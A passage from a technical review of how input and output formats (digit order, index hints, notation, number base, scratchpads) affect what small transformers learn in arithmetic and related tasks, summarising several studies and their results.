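- reversed digits, in the operands as well as the answer;
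- index hints, starting at a random point in an ordered list of 102 symbols;
- FIRE, a position encoding that adjusts attention by a learned function of the distance between tokens;
- randomised positions, which expose the network in training to position values as large as those in the test.

Starting the hints at a random point in the list avoids the problem with `10e15`, because the network sees every symbol during training. In the best of ten runs, accuracy was above 98% on 100-digit sums, 2.5 times the training length. The best earlier result was reportedly 1.5 times the training length.

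Removing the index hints ruined the result with all four position encodings tested. With two of the encodings, the networks struggled even with 40-digit sums, a length they had trained on. Writing the digits in the usual order did less damage. Networks trained this way with FIRE and index hints still generalised to some extent, though their accuracy declined beyond 60 digits.

The mistakes also suggest that finding the right digits to add is harder than adding them. Errors were about as common with a carry as without one. Networks trained on 10-digit sums often got 11-digit sums wrong by adding digits next to the correct ones. Zhou, Alon and colleagues tried to prevent this by writing each pair of matching digits side by side, but the networks then put the results in the wrong places in the answer.

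A position encoding can supply the same information as index hints. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) uses "abacus embeddings", which give each digit an embedding for its place within its number.

The examples then need no extra marks. This suggests that index hints help mainly by showing where each digit belongs, and that the network doesn't have to learn a new way to add from them.

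### The same format with different seeds

The 98% figure comes from the best run. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten networks on the same data in the same order, with different starting weights. All ten had a training loss close to zero and perfect accuracy on the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy on much longer sums differed widely. Changing the order of the data while keeping the starting weights fixed also made a large difference. We can therefore learn little about a typical run by comparing best runs.

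Part of this spread may exist because some runs, including two with almost no correct answers, learned a shortcut instead of the real algorithm. In the rest, over 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, so the less accurate networks could be using the same algorithm as the more accurate ones, but less reliably. Even a low error rate per digit spoils many long answers. A network that gets one digit in 200 wrong, at random, will get only about 60% of 100-digit answers entirely right.

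The range of number lengths in training mattered too. Networks trained on up to 10 digits didn't generalise to longer numbers, those trained on up to 20 digits reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and only those trained on up to 40 reached 100. Network size mattered less. With FIRE, a network of 268 million weights did worse than one of 25 million, and one of 5 million reached 80% on 100-digit sums. So when a format fails to generalise in a small experiment, it may be because the training numbers were too short.

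Outside arithmetic, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) links length generalisation more directly to the algorithm a network learns. Its tasks include checking brackets and tracking a state that flips between two values. Networks trained in the ordinary way failed on longer inputs, and randomly shifting the positions during training only partly helped. Combining a scratchpad with a bias towards recent tokens led networks to learn a step-by-step solution that worked on longer inputs. Because the experiment changed both the format and the attention mechanism, the improvement can't be attributed to the format alone.

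### Length generalisation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still have no settled explanation of when length generalisation happens. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, from March 2026, says the mechanisms that make it vary from problem to problem are unclear. It notes that scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and data, do not predict length generalisation. It cites networks that were trained on 30-digit numbers and could handle 60 digits, but gained little from extra data beyond a certain amount. The signpost tokens that Kraus and colleagues proposed in 2026 serve much the same purpose as index hints, and come with a theory of why they should work.

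Large commercial models still had this problem in 2025. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have newer successors. The models had to add two numbers of equal length and write just the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually did the sum that way.

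Two kinds of error accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One was misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. The other was a wrong carry in a close case, where the model carries from a column that adds to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds to 10. Small networks have the same trouble finding matching digits and working out the carry before writing the lower digits.

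Misalignment also seems to depend on how the tokenizer splits numbers. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left and puts any one or two left over in a final group, so a group's place value depends on the number's length. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often misaligned numbers by three places, and the Gemini models by one. These patterns fit the training experiments, but they come from prompting finished models. Testing whether GPT-5 would have learned to add differently with another grouping would require retraining it with that grouping.

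## Parentheses, operator notation and number bases

An expression with more than one operation raises a problem that a single sum does not, because the reader has to work out which numbers each operation applies to. Here is 2+3×4 in four notations:

| Notation | Expression | Tokens | How to find what each operator applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| infix (the usual form) | `2+3×4` | 5 | know that × comes before + |
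| infix with redundant parentheses | `2+(3×4)` | 7 | match each closing parenthesis to its opening one |
| prefix | `+ 2 × 3 4` | 5 | count the operands after each operator |
| postfix | `2 3 4 × +` | 5 | count the operands before each operator |

When a network reaches the 3 in the first line, the tokens it has processed so far don't determine whether the 3 belongs to the plus sign or to a later operator.

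Parentheses make it possible to find which part of an expression to work out first by counting, instead of using the rule that × comes before +. The count goes up by one at every opening parenthesis and down by one at every closing parenthesis, and the part with the highest count comes first.

Prefix notation needs a different count, the number of values still missing. The count starts at 1, for the whole expression. Each operator raises it by one, because an operator fills one place and opens two, and each number lowers it by one. In `+ 2 × 3 4`, the count after each symbol is 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, and the expression is complete when the count reaches 0. The plus sign comes first, but the addition can't be done until 3×4 is known.

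In postfix notation, each operator applies immediately to the two most recent values. In 2 3 4 × +, the × replaces 3 and 4 with 12, and the + then adds 2 and 12. This is less simple for a transformer because the 12 is not a token in the expression, so the network has to store it at some position and find it again.

Prefix and postfix notation never need parentheses. For example, (2+3)×4 becomes `× + 2 3 4` in prefix notation. These notations re-encode the same expression, and converting from infix to either one both moves the operators and removes any parentheses the infix form needs.

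### Writing expressions for word problems

Griffith and Kalita (2019), in *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems Automatically Using Transformer and Unambiguous Representations*, suspected that parentheses make expressions harder to produce. They trained transformers to turn word problems into expressions, which ordinary software could then evaluate. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each, has 4 left after a ride, and wants to know what the ride cost. The infix answer is `(13-4)*9` and the postfix answer is `13 4 - 9 *`, so a network writing infix has to place two parentheses correctly that postfix doesn't need.

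They trained separate networks for each notation on four sets of problems. These are the results for a two-layer transformer without pretraining, averaged over three random splits of the data:

| Problem set | Infix | Prefix | Postfix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2: addition and subtraction, with some irrelevant numbers | 77.2% | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| CC: two-step problems | 76.7% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| IL: one-step problems | 66.7% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
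| MAWPS: a larger mixed collection | 61.5% | 84.7% | 83.1% |

Infix did far worse on three of the four sets, but the IL row counts against the proposed explanation. IL problems take one step, so they have a single operator and need no parentheses, yet infix fell furthest behind on them. Something else must account for at least part of the gap. The tokenizer may have handled infix badly, for instance, but the results don't show whether it did.

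The test sets were also small. Griffith and Kalita held out 5% of each collection, about 28 problems for IL and 20 for AI2. One or two problems could account for small differences between prefix and postfix, but not for a gap of 27 points. *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems with Transformers and Preprocessing of Problem Text* (Griffith and Kalita, 2021) gives the same figures for these networks, so the two papers together contain only one comparison of notations.

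### Networks that count parentheses

When parentheses are in the input, a network can use them to decide what to calculate first. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, designed a very small transformer that does this. It has a single layer, which it applies repeatedly, and as few as 280 adjustable numbers. Its position encoding keeps the running count of parentheses described above. In each round, the network

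1. finds the most deeply nested parts of the expression;
2. works out each of them separately;
3. replaces each with its value and leaves everything else unchanged.

In arithmetic modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit of a result, `((1+2)*(3+4))` becomes `(3*7)` after one round and 1 after the next. The network stops when no parentheses remain.

Ito and colleagues trained this design from random starting weights on expressions with one or two levels of nesting. All ten arithmetic runs reached an exact solution, as did nine of ten runs on true-or-false logic. The successful networks made no errors on expressions with 3 to 30 levels.

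To check whether the parentheses alone were responsible, they trained a more standard looped transformer, which also reuses its layers, on the same parenthesised data. On the logic task, with learned position encodings, all five runs mastered two levels of nesting, but at three levels their average accuracy was 55%, where guessing gives 50%. So fully parenthesised training data did not lead an ordinary design to learn the general procedure. The successful design had the counting step built into its structure and only had to learn which symbols to count.

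The design can't show what happens without parentheses, because they are the only thing to count. Ito and colleagues say that removing them would change the task to discovering the structure.

A format and a mechanism can depend closely on each other. In ListOps, a set of tasks written in prefix notation, an expression can look like `(MAX (MIN 8 3 5) (SM 4 7 6))`, where SM adds numbers modulo 10. The closing parenthesis of the first inner part comes directly before the opening parenthesis of the second, whereas in infix notation an operator always separates the parts. The network distinguishes parts by the gaps between them, so it would have treated these two as one. Ito and colleagues fixed this by writing each closing parenthesis as two tokens, the second a constant blank that this network needs to find where a part ends.

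Parse brackets mark the grammar of a sentence much as parentheses mark the structure of a calculation. *Transformer Grammars* (2022) belongs to a line of work that builds grammatical structure into transformer language models. Parse brackets can add information that the plain sentence lacks. In "I saw the man with the telescope", the last phrase can describe the seeing or the man, and whoever adds the brackets has to choose. A network trained on the bracketed version may do better because of that extra information alone.

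### Taking redundant symbols away

Neither the word problems nor the counting network isolates the effect of redundant parentheses. Isolating it would require training two groups of identical networks, one on expressions like `2+3×4` and the other on `2+(3×4)`, with several seeds in each group. A closer comparison, from language, removes parentheses instead of adding them.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a benchmark in which a network reads an English sentence and writes its meaning as a logical form. The test sentences combine familiar words and phrases in ways that do not appear in the training data. For "Liam held the boy beside a table", part of the logical form is `hold . agent ( x _ 1 , Liam )`, which means that Liam did the holding. The 1 is the position of "held" in the sentence, counting from 0.

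In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) removed symbols from these logical forms without changing their meaning. They trained 20 networks from scratch on each version, using a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads tokens one at a time.

| Version | Example | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | `hold . agent ( x _ 1 , Liam )` | 81.3% | 32.1% |
| no `x _` | `hold . agent ( 1 , Liam )` | 83.6% | 34.9% |
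| no `x _` or parentheses | `hold . agent 1 , Liam` | 82.8% | 39.6% |
| no `x _`, parentheses or commas | `hold . agent 1 Liam` | 83.4% | 36.5% |

The second and third versions differ only in their parentheses. Without them, the transformer scored slightly lower and the LSTM somewhat higher, but for both networks the margins of error overlap. The transformer's accuracy fell more clearly, from 91.9% to 86.0%, on the part of the test where a name used only as a subject in training appears as an object. Redundant parentheses may therefore help a transformer in some cases, but these parentheses were in the network's output, so the result is little evidence about parentheses in its input.

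Removing `x _` had a larger effect on some parts of the test. In one part, the name "Paula" appears in training only as a word on its own, but in the test it is the object of a sentence. The transformer's accuracy on this part rose from 62.4% to 81.1%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause is how often one token follows another. In the training data, `x` follows a comma 44,846 times, while the most common name, Emma, does so 4,279 times. After writing a comma, the network is therefore strongly biased toward `x`. Without the prefix, many different numbers share those 44,846 places, so no single token has such a large advantage over a name.

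The dollar signs in Lee and colleagues' sums raised accuracy and this prefix lowered it, although neither adds information. That is possibly because a dollar sign appears at the edge of an example, where the network has no alternatives to distinguish, while `x` adds another option at a point where the network has to predict the right name.

### A benchmark that partly tested its own notation

Removing symbols barely improved results on the hardest parts of the benchmark. In one of these, phrases such as "on the table" appear only after an object in the training sentences, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table", but after a subject in the test sentences, as in "The cake on the table burned". Earlier networks scored about 0%, which looked like evidence that they couldn't combine familiar phrases in a new way.

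Wu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the numbering. Objects come late in a sentence, so phrases of this type always had high position numbers in training, but they needed low ones at test. To break this link, the researchers added training sentences with another kind of phrase after the subject, such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". The transformer's accuracy on the original test was 24.7% when these added phrases had a new label, `acl`, and 82.7% when they had `nmod`, the label that the logical forms already used for phrases like "on the table".

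The added sentences make the test easier, so format isn't the only cause of the rise from zero. But both versions used the same English sentences, and the choice of label made a 58-point difference. With `nmod`, the network had already been trained to write that label for a phrase after a subject, which is what the test requires.

Another hard part tests deeper nesting, as in "Noah knew that Emma said that John saw that the cat painted". Deeper nesting makes sentences longer, so they need position numbers that never occur in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the words, which introduced the high numbers without adding deeper nesting. Accuracy rose well above the best published results.

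The numbering had also made parts of the benchmark too easy. When Wu and colleagues replaced the position numbers with random ones, used consistently within each example, both types of network did worse, apparently because they had been relying on the match between the numbers and the word order. An incidental feature of a format can therefore make a model seem less or more capable than it is.

Rewriting examples can also change their meaning by accident. An earlier version of the benchmark left out the numbers, and networks scored much higher on it. But it represents "A zebra needs to walk" with two separate mentions of a zebra, so the logical form means that a zebra needs some zebra to walk, possibly a different one. Networks scored higher partly because they no longer had to do the difficult step of showing that both mentions refer to the same animal.

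### Naming the pieces in chess

Researchers can add a structure mark to chess notation in training and leave it out of the test. In the usual notation, `Bb5` means that a bishop moves to the square b5. UCI, a notation for chess programs, writes the same move as `f1b5`, giving the starting and finishing squares. Because UCI doesn't name the piece that moved, a network trained on UCI games has to infer it from the earlier moves.

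*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) uses UCI chess notation because a move's starting square identifies the piece being moved. An experimenter can give the network the start of a game followed by `f1` and look at the square it predicts next. If a bishop is on f1 and the network predicts g1, it has probably lost track of the piece, because a bishop can't move sideways.

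*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) adds the piece's name before some or all moves in the training games, but never in the test games. A network trained with the names gets no extra information at test time, so any advantage over one trained without them would have to come from its weights. Adding names to only some moves also keeps most training moves in the test format. If every training move had a name, the network would face an unfamiliar format at test time and might score poorly for that reason alone.

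### Divisors that show in the last digit

The base in which a number is written can make some facts about it easy to read and others hard. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to find the largest number that divides two numbers exactly. The inputs went up to a million, and only the base changed between formats. He measured accuracy on random pairs and counted how many of the possible answers from 1 to 100 each transformer could get right.

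| Base | Prime factors of the base | Accuracy | Answers from 1 to 100 it gets right | Accuracy with more small numbers in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 81.6% | 7 | 94.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 68.9% | 5 | 96.5% |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.7% | 13 | 97.6% |
| 11 | 11 | 61.8% | 2 | 97.4% |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 94.7% | 27 | 98.2% |
| 31 | 31 | 61.3% | 2 | 97.2% |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 96.8% | 38 | 98.1% |

These results are the best of several runs. About 61% of random pairs have no common divisor above 1, so a network that always answers 1 would score about 61%. In base 31, the network had learned almost nothing beyond answering 1.

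The reason is that a base splits a number into a multiple of the base plus the last digit. In base 10, 45 is 10×4 + 5. Since 10 is a multiple of 5, the first part always is too, so the last digit alone shows whether 5 divides the number. The last digit doesn't show whether 3 divides it, because 10 is not a multiple of 3. Both 15 and 25 end in 5, but 3 divides only 15.

One example is 45 and 60, whose greatest common divisor is 15. A base-30 digit can be anything from 0 to 29, so the table separates digits with commas.

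| Base | 45 | 60 | What the last digits show | Network's usual answer for such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101101 | 111100 | 45 is odd, so 2 is not a common divisor | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 60 | 5 divides both | 5 |
| 30 | 1, 15 | 2, 0 | 15 divides both | 15 |

Charton found that each network could recognise a certain list of divisors, built from the prime factors of its base. For almost every pair of inputs, it answered with the largest number on the list that divided both, so even its wrong answers were predictable.

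Larger networks didn't overcome the limit. In base 30, a network with under 300,000 weights reached 93.3% and one with 714 million reached 93.4%. In base 31, networks of every size scored about 61%.

Changing the training examples overcame much of the problem. In the first experiments, 90% of the inputs were above 100,000, so pairs like 6 and 9 almost never appeared. When Charton trained on as many one-digit numbers as six-digit ones, accuracy rose to between 94% and 99% in every base, as the last column shows. The networks still learned the divisors of the base first, but then learned other small primes. In base 10, the number of answers between 1 and 100 that they got right rose from 13 to 48.

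These networks use broadly the same algorithm, which is to test for a list of divisors and answer with the largest that fits, but their lists differ. Two networks may also test for the same divisor in different ways. In base 30, the last digit shows whether 3 divides a number, while in base 10 the network has to use all the digits. Charton inferred the rules only from inputs and outputs, so his results can't show how a base-10 network carries out that test.

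### Grouping decimal digits

The same experiments give some evidence about grouping digits into tokens, because base 100 and base 1000 amount to decimal notation with the digits in groups of two or three. The number 123456 becomes 12, 34, 56 in base 100 and 123, 456 in base 1000.

Under the original training, grouping made almost no difference. Networks using bases 10, 100 and 1000 all scored 84.7%, with 13, 13 and 14 correct answers. This fits Charton's explanation, because these bases have the same prime factors, 2 and 5. With more small numbers in training, larger groups did better, and the networks got 48, 60 and 71 answers right.

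The groups in Charton's encoding start from the right, unlike those in GPT-5's tokenizer, so the last token always contains the units digit. Charton's comparison therefore shows the effect of group size when the alignment is fixed, while the problem Bie and colleagues found with GPT-5 concerns the alignment.

### One calculation in 56 bases

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, used a task with a different relation to the number base. Its rule comes from the Collatz sequence, the subject of a famous unsolved problem. An odd number n is replaced with (3n+1)/2 repeatedly until the result is even, and that result is then halved until it is odd. From 7, three upward steps and one halving give 7, 11, 17, 26, 13. The network is given only 7 and must output 13.

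They trained a network for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each.

| Base | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16, 24, 32 | 99.7% |
| 2, 10 | 95–99% |
| 9, 15, 17 | 81–82% |
| 7, 21, 25 | 70–71% |
| 5, 13, 19 | 55–56% |
| 11 | 37% |
| 3 | 25% |

Base 38 reached a little over 80%, every other even base reached at least 88%, and most odd bases stayed below 80%.

The hard part is knowing how many steps of each kind to take, and the last digits of the number in base 2 determine both counts. The number of upward steps is the number of 1s at the end. For example, 7 is 111 in base 2, so it takes three upward steps. The digits just before those 1s determine the number of halvings. Each base-16 digit represents four base-2 digits, so the last one or two usually contain all the information the network needs. In an odd base, even telling whether a number is odd requires every digit. For example,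 23 is 212 in base 3, and it is odd because 2+1+2 is odd.

Here the base determined how many cases a network learned, whereas with greatest common divisors it determined which ones. All the networks learned the same groups of inputs in the same order, starting with numbers that need one upward step and one halving. These make up a quarter of all odd numbers, and the base-3 network learned only these. The base-11 network also learned numbers with two upward steps and one halving, which make up another eighth. The networks for bases 15 and 17 were either both right or both wrong on 98% of 100,000 test inputs.

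The networks' mistakes were also similar. In most odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were exactly the right answer times a small power of two, such as 2, 4 or 8. The network had done the calculation correctly but with too few halvings, stopping at the largest number of halvings it had learned for that type of input. In most even bases, many wrong answers were close to such a multiple but not equal to it. Correct answers are always odd, and in an even base an odd number ends in an odd digit. The networks had learned to end their answers with an odd digit, while an exact multiple would end in an even one. In base 26, these answers usually missed the multiple by 1, 13 or 169.

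This is good behavioural evidence that the networks learned one procedure to different extents, though it would be more conclusive with several seeds for each base or an examination of the networks' internal values. The procedure must differ between bases in at least one step, because a base-16 network can read the end of the base-2 form from the last digits, while a base-15 network has to combine all the digits.

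## Training dynamics: the order in which skills are learned under different formats

Charton and Narayanan's networks learned the same groups of numbers in the same order in every base, and the base mainly determined how many of those groups they learned. To see this pattern, researchers have to track the error on each part of the task, such as each digit of an answer, rather than only the final accuracy.

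Whole-answer accuracy hides a lot of progress because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a network has to write four digits, and it always gets two right and guesses the other two. Only 1% of its answers are completely correct. When it learns a third digit, the figure rises to 10%, and when it learns the fourth, it rises to 100%. The accuracy curve stays low for a long time and then jumps, although the network had learned three of the four digits before the jump.

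Plotting a separate learning curve for each skill also helps to distinguish a format that delays learning from one that changes the order in which skills are learned. If networks trained on two formats go through the same stages at different speeds, a delay is the simpler explanation. A different order means that the networks learned differently, even if they ended up with the same skills.

### The highest digit comes first in both formats

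Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, recorded the error on each answer digit while small transformers learned to add four numbers. They used the same 10.6-million-weight design as Lee and colleagues and trained the models on a million sums of numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 999. One sum is written `349+102+382+907=1740` in plain format and `349+102+382+907=0471` in reverse format. They flipped reversed answers back before scoring them, so "the thousands digit" means the same digit in both formats.

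In both formats, the networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units. In plain format, the network also writes the digits in this order. In reverse format, it writes the units first, so partway through training it would write poor guesses for the first digits and end with a good thousands digit.

Learning was also slower with the reverse format. The plain-format network learned the tens digit after about 25,000 training steps and the units digit after about 40,000. After 60,000 steps, the answers of a reverse-format network were still scattered around the correct values. Its error curves had long flat stretches with sharp drops between them.

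The network still learned the highest digit first when Zhao and colleagues wrote the answer digits in two scrambled orders, when they reversed the digits of the operands, and when they repeated the reverse-format run with two more seeds. Replacing the position encoding also left the order unchanged, but with either of two common alternatives, the reverse-format network failed to learn the units digit in more than two million steps. The evidence on speed is weaker because they give no error bars for the gap between the plain and reverse formats.

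The difference between the network's answer and the correct one also roughly followed a bell curve around zero, which narrowed as training went on. Yiqiao Zhong, a co-author (not the Zhong of the Clock and Pizza study), takes this as a sign that the network solves addition by successive approximation and doesn't learn the rules of addition.

That goes further than the evidence. A network that gets the thousands and hundreds digits right and guesses the rest is never off by more than 99, so some of the narrowing follows from the digit order. And approximation alone can't explain how the network eventually gets nearly every units digit right.

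### Which digits give a clue to the answer

Zhao and colleagues explain the order by measuring how much a single digit in the question reveals about each digit of the answer. Their measure is mutual information, which for two quantities X and Y is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. The result is zero if X and Y are independent, and positive if knowing one helps predict the other. I(X; Y | Z) is the same quantity when Z is already known.

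Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the hundreds, tens and units digits of the first number, and let e₀, e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the answer's digits from the thousands down. The carry out of column i is cᵢ₋₁, so c₀ is the carry out of the hundreds column. For operands drawn evenly from 0 to 999, the theorem has three parts:

- I(a₁; e₀) > 0. The first number's hundreds digit gives a clue to the answer's thousands digit.
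- I(aᵢ; eⱼ) = 0 for every j > 0. No single digit of the first number gives any clue to the answer's hundreds, tens or units digit.
- I(aᵢ; eᵢ | cᵢ₋₁) > 0 for i = 1, 2, 3. Each digit does give a clue to the answer digit in its own column once the carry out of that column is known.

The same holds for the other three numbers. The clue in the first part is strong. The total reaches 2000 about 19% of the time when the first number has a 0 in the hundreds place, and about 81% of the time when it has a 9.

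For the second part, suppose the first number ends in 9. The other three units digits are random, so the last digit of their sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Adding the 9 leaves all ten digits equally likely. But if we know that the units column produces no carry, the other three digits must all be 0 and the answer must end in 9. The third part describes this kind of clue.

A network can therefore begin with the thousands digit. This digit is also the carry out of the hundreds column, since nothing else contributes to it, so learning it makes the clue for the hundreds digit available. The next carry takes some work to find. If h is the sum of the four hundreds digits, then

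h + c₁ = e₁ + 10 × e₀

In the example, h = 3+1+3+9 = 16 and the answer begins with 17, so the carry from the tens column is 17 − 16 = 1. Once that carry is known, each tens digit in the question provides information about the answer's tens digit. The same subtraction one column down gives the carry from the units.

This may also explain why the reverse format was slower. In plain format, the higher digits of the answer are already written when the network predicts a lower one, so it can use them to work out the carry. In reverse format, the higher digits come later, so the network can't attend to them. Zhao and colleagues describe a conflict between the output format and the order in which the network learns, but they don't test this mechanism.

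The theory was compared with the course of training by calculating, from the network's predictions at each stage, how strongly its answer digits depended on the digits in the question. Each sharp fall in the loss coincided with one of these dependencies rising to its level in the training data. This match supports the theory, but it can't show that the network represents carries internally.

Multiplication provides a further check, because its units digit does have a direct clue. An even multiplier always gives an even last digit, and a multiplier of 5 always gives 0 or 5. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the networks learned the units digit early, while their accuracy also spread downwards from the highest digit. This happened in both plain and reverse formats.

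### Taking one digit out of training

If the lower digits depend on clues from the higher ones, removing a high digit from training should stop the network from learning the others. Zhao and colleagues first removed a digit by replacing it with a random one in every training answer. They then left the answers correct and set the loss for one digit to zero, so errors on that digit did not affect the weights.

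| Change to the training answers | Plain format | Reverse format |
|---|---|---|
| random thousands digit | network learns none of the lower digits | network learns none of the lower digits |
| random hundreds digit | network learns tens and units about five times more slowly | tens error stays above 20%; network doesn't learn units |
| random tens digit | – | network still learns units |
| random units digit | – | network learns all the higher digits |
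| no loss on thousands digit | – | hundreds, tens and units errors stay near 90% |
| no loss on hundreds digit | – | tens and units errors stay near 90% |

A network guessing among ten digits would have an error of 90%. The last two rows rule out that random digits merely added noise to training, because every digit in those answers was correct.

Without a loss on the thousands digit, the network did no better than guessing in 800,000 steps. This is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for reversing the answer. In reverse format the units digit comes first and depends on only four digits of the question, which is the kind of simplicity that Lee and colleagues' lemma about the format describes.

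The four digits together determine the answer's units digit, but any three of them give no information about it. Abbe and colleagues' product of k bits has the same property, which leaves training no partial success to build on.

The other rows don't fit a strict chain from each digit to the next. With random tens digits, the chain should break before the units, but the network learned the units anyway. One possible explanation, still untested, is that the network needs to learn how to add a column only once. It could learn this in the hundreds column, where the thousands digit provides a clue, and then use much the same weights for the other columns.

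The formats also differ in the hundreds row, where random hundreds digits only delayed the plain-format network but kept the reverse-format network from learning the units at all. The plain-format network learned the tens after about 125,000 steps and the units after about 200,000. Both formats led to the same order of learning, but the digits learned later depended on the earlier ones to different degrees.

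### Writing out the columns

A scratchpad can supply some of the missing clues directly. Zhao and colleagues tested two, both of which use brackets to group the digits by place value. For the earlier example, 349+102+382+907, the shorter one is

`=100(3+1+3+9)+10(4+0+8+0)+1(9+2+2+7)=1740`

and the longer one also adds up each column:

`=100(3+1+3+9)+10(4+0+8+0)+1(9+2+2+7)=100(16)+10(12)+1(20)=1740`

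Both made learning much faster. The characters column below counts the whole example, including the question.

| Format | Steps needed | Characters per example | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| no scratchpad | about 60,000 | 20 | highest digit first, then downwards |
| columns grouped | 10,000 | 56 | highest digit first, then downwards |
| columns grouped and added | 1,000 | 77 | highest digit first, then the other three almost together |

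The advantage of scratchpads is smaller when measured in characters processed instead of training steps, because the scratchpad examples are longer. Training with the shorter scratchpad takes about half as many characters as training without one, while the longer scratchpad takes only about a fifteenth as many.

The shorter scratchpad seems to speed up learning without changing its order. It brings matching digits together, so the network doesn't have to search for them, but it gives no sums or carries. The longer scratchpad partly changes the order. Once the network has written 16, 12 and 20, it no longer has to add four digits in any column to produce the final answer, so the clues that determined which columns it learned first matter less.

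Neither scratchpad led the network to learn the units digit first and work upwards, as a person would. The scratchpads also don't isolate the effect of the brackets, because each adds brackets, place-value labels and regrouped digits together. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a version with the regrouped digits but no brackets.

### Larger networks and an encoder-only exception

The order doesn't seem to come from using a very small network. Zhao and colleagues trained versions with about 20 million and 100 million weights, and both learned the highest digit first. These larger versions needed more steps.

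They also fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model with a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, it got none of the four-number sums right. It then learned in the same order from plain-format examples, though it had not reached full accuracy when training stopped after 200,000 steps. Pythia had presumably seen some ordinary arithmetic in pretraining, but it still didn't start with the units.

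Changing how attention works had more effect. The encoder-only variant lets every position in the text so far attend to every other, including later ones, and recalculates everything after each new digit. When Zhao and colleagues trained it on reversed answers, the thousands and hundreds digits still improved first. The tens began to improve before the units, but the error on the units later fell below the error on the tens.

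The highest-first pattern depends on the architecture as well as the data. Earlier work found that the encoder-only design needs fewer examples and generalises better to longer inputs. It is not known whether the altered order is related to those advantages.

### Interference between skills

In some tasks, a network learns several skills at once, and learning one can temporarily make it worse at another. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to compare two four-digit numbers and write >, < or =. It first learned to compare the thousands digits. Around step 200, as it began learning when to write "=", it got worse at pairs such as 9157 and 1157, which differ only in the thousands place. The three matching digits apparently made it more likely to write "=". It later learned both skills.

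Interference can also remain when training ends. A network trained to sort four numbers sometimes swapped digits between numbers, so that 6589 and 6682 could come out as 6582 and 6689. These swaps affected 6.63% of test lists in which the hundreds and units digits of the two middle numbers were in opposite orders, and 3.61% of lists in which they were in the same order.

A format that changes the order in which a model learns skills might change which mistakes persist. These experiments varied the test numbers but not the format, so they show only that this is possible.

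### Why the two studies of reversal disagree

Lee and colleagues found that reversing the answer helped, while Zhao and colleagues found that it slowed learning. These results conflict only on speed and accuracy, because Lee's team didn't report the order in which their networks learned the digits. Both teams used the same network design, but their experiments differed in several other ways.

| | Lee and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Has anyone tested the difference? |
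|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers added | two | four | for the order of learning |
| Distinct training sums | 500 to 40,000 | 1 million | no |
| Choice of sums | balanced by length and carries | evenly random | for plain format only |
| Separation of examples | dollar signs, in the main reverse format only | one padded example per sequence | partly |
| Main measure | accuracy against number of examples | error against training steps | no |

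The last row may matter most. Lee and colleagues tested how few distinct sums a network needs, training every plain and reverse network for 5,000 steps. Each step used 256 sequences of about 18 sums, so each network processed about 23 million sums. A network trained on 10,000 distinct sums therefore processed each one about 2,300 times.

Zhao and colleagues studied how quickly a network learns when it has many examples. By step 40,000, their plain-format network had processed about 20 million examples, with each sum appearing only about 20 times. The earlier study used a similar amount of training in total, which makes it less likely that its plain-format networks stopped training too soon and more likely that they had too few different sums to learn from.

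Both findings could therefore be correct. The reverse format may help a network find the general rule from a small set of examples, while the plain format may let it reduce its errors faster when the set is large. Nobody seems to have tested this. A test would require training networks on each format with both small and large sets, and recording whether they find the general rule and how fast their errors fall.

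The number of operands could also matter. To write the first digit of a reversed answer, a network adding two numbers must learn 100 combinations of units digits. With four numbers, there are 10,000 combinations, and the carry can be anything from 0 to 3. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on two-number sums in both formats and again found that they learned the highest digit first, but drew no conclusion about which format was faster for these sums.

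The reverse-format networks were more reliable when trained to add fewer numbers. On sums with the largest possible carry in every column, accuracy was 99.99% with two numbers, 99.48% with three and 95.17% with four.

Sampling is a less likely explanation. Balancing the carries makes the digits of a sum slightly dependent on one another, so the quantities that are zero in the theorem are no longer exactly zero, and the units digits may offer a weak clue from the start. But in a plain-format test with padded numbers, Lee and colleagues got 97.74% accuracy with random sums and 98.29% with balanced carries. They didn't report whether balancing changes the benefit of reversal.

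Delimiters explain part of the gap between formats in the earlier study, but the reverse format still needed fewer examples when both formats had dollar signs. In the later study, each sequence normally held a single sum, so it was clear where each sum ended. Zhao and colleagues also tried joining the sums and cutting the text at random points, much as in the earlier experiments, and the network still learned the highest digit first.

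### Symbols and sentences

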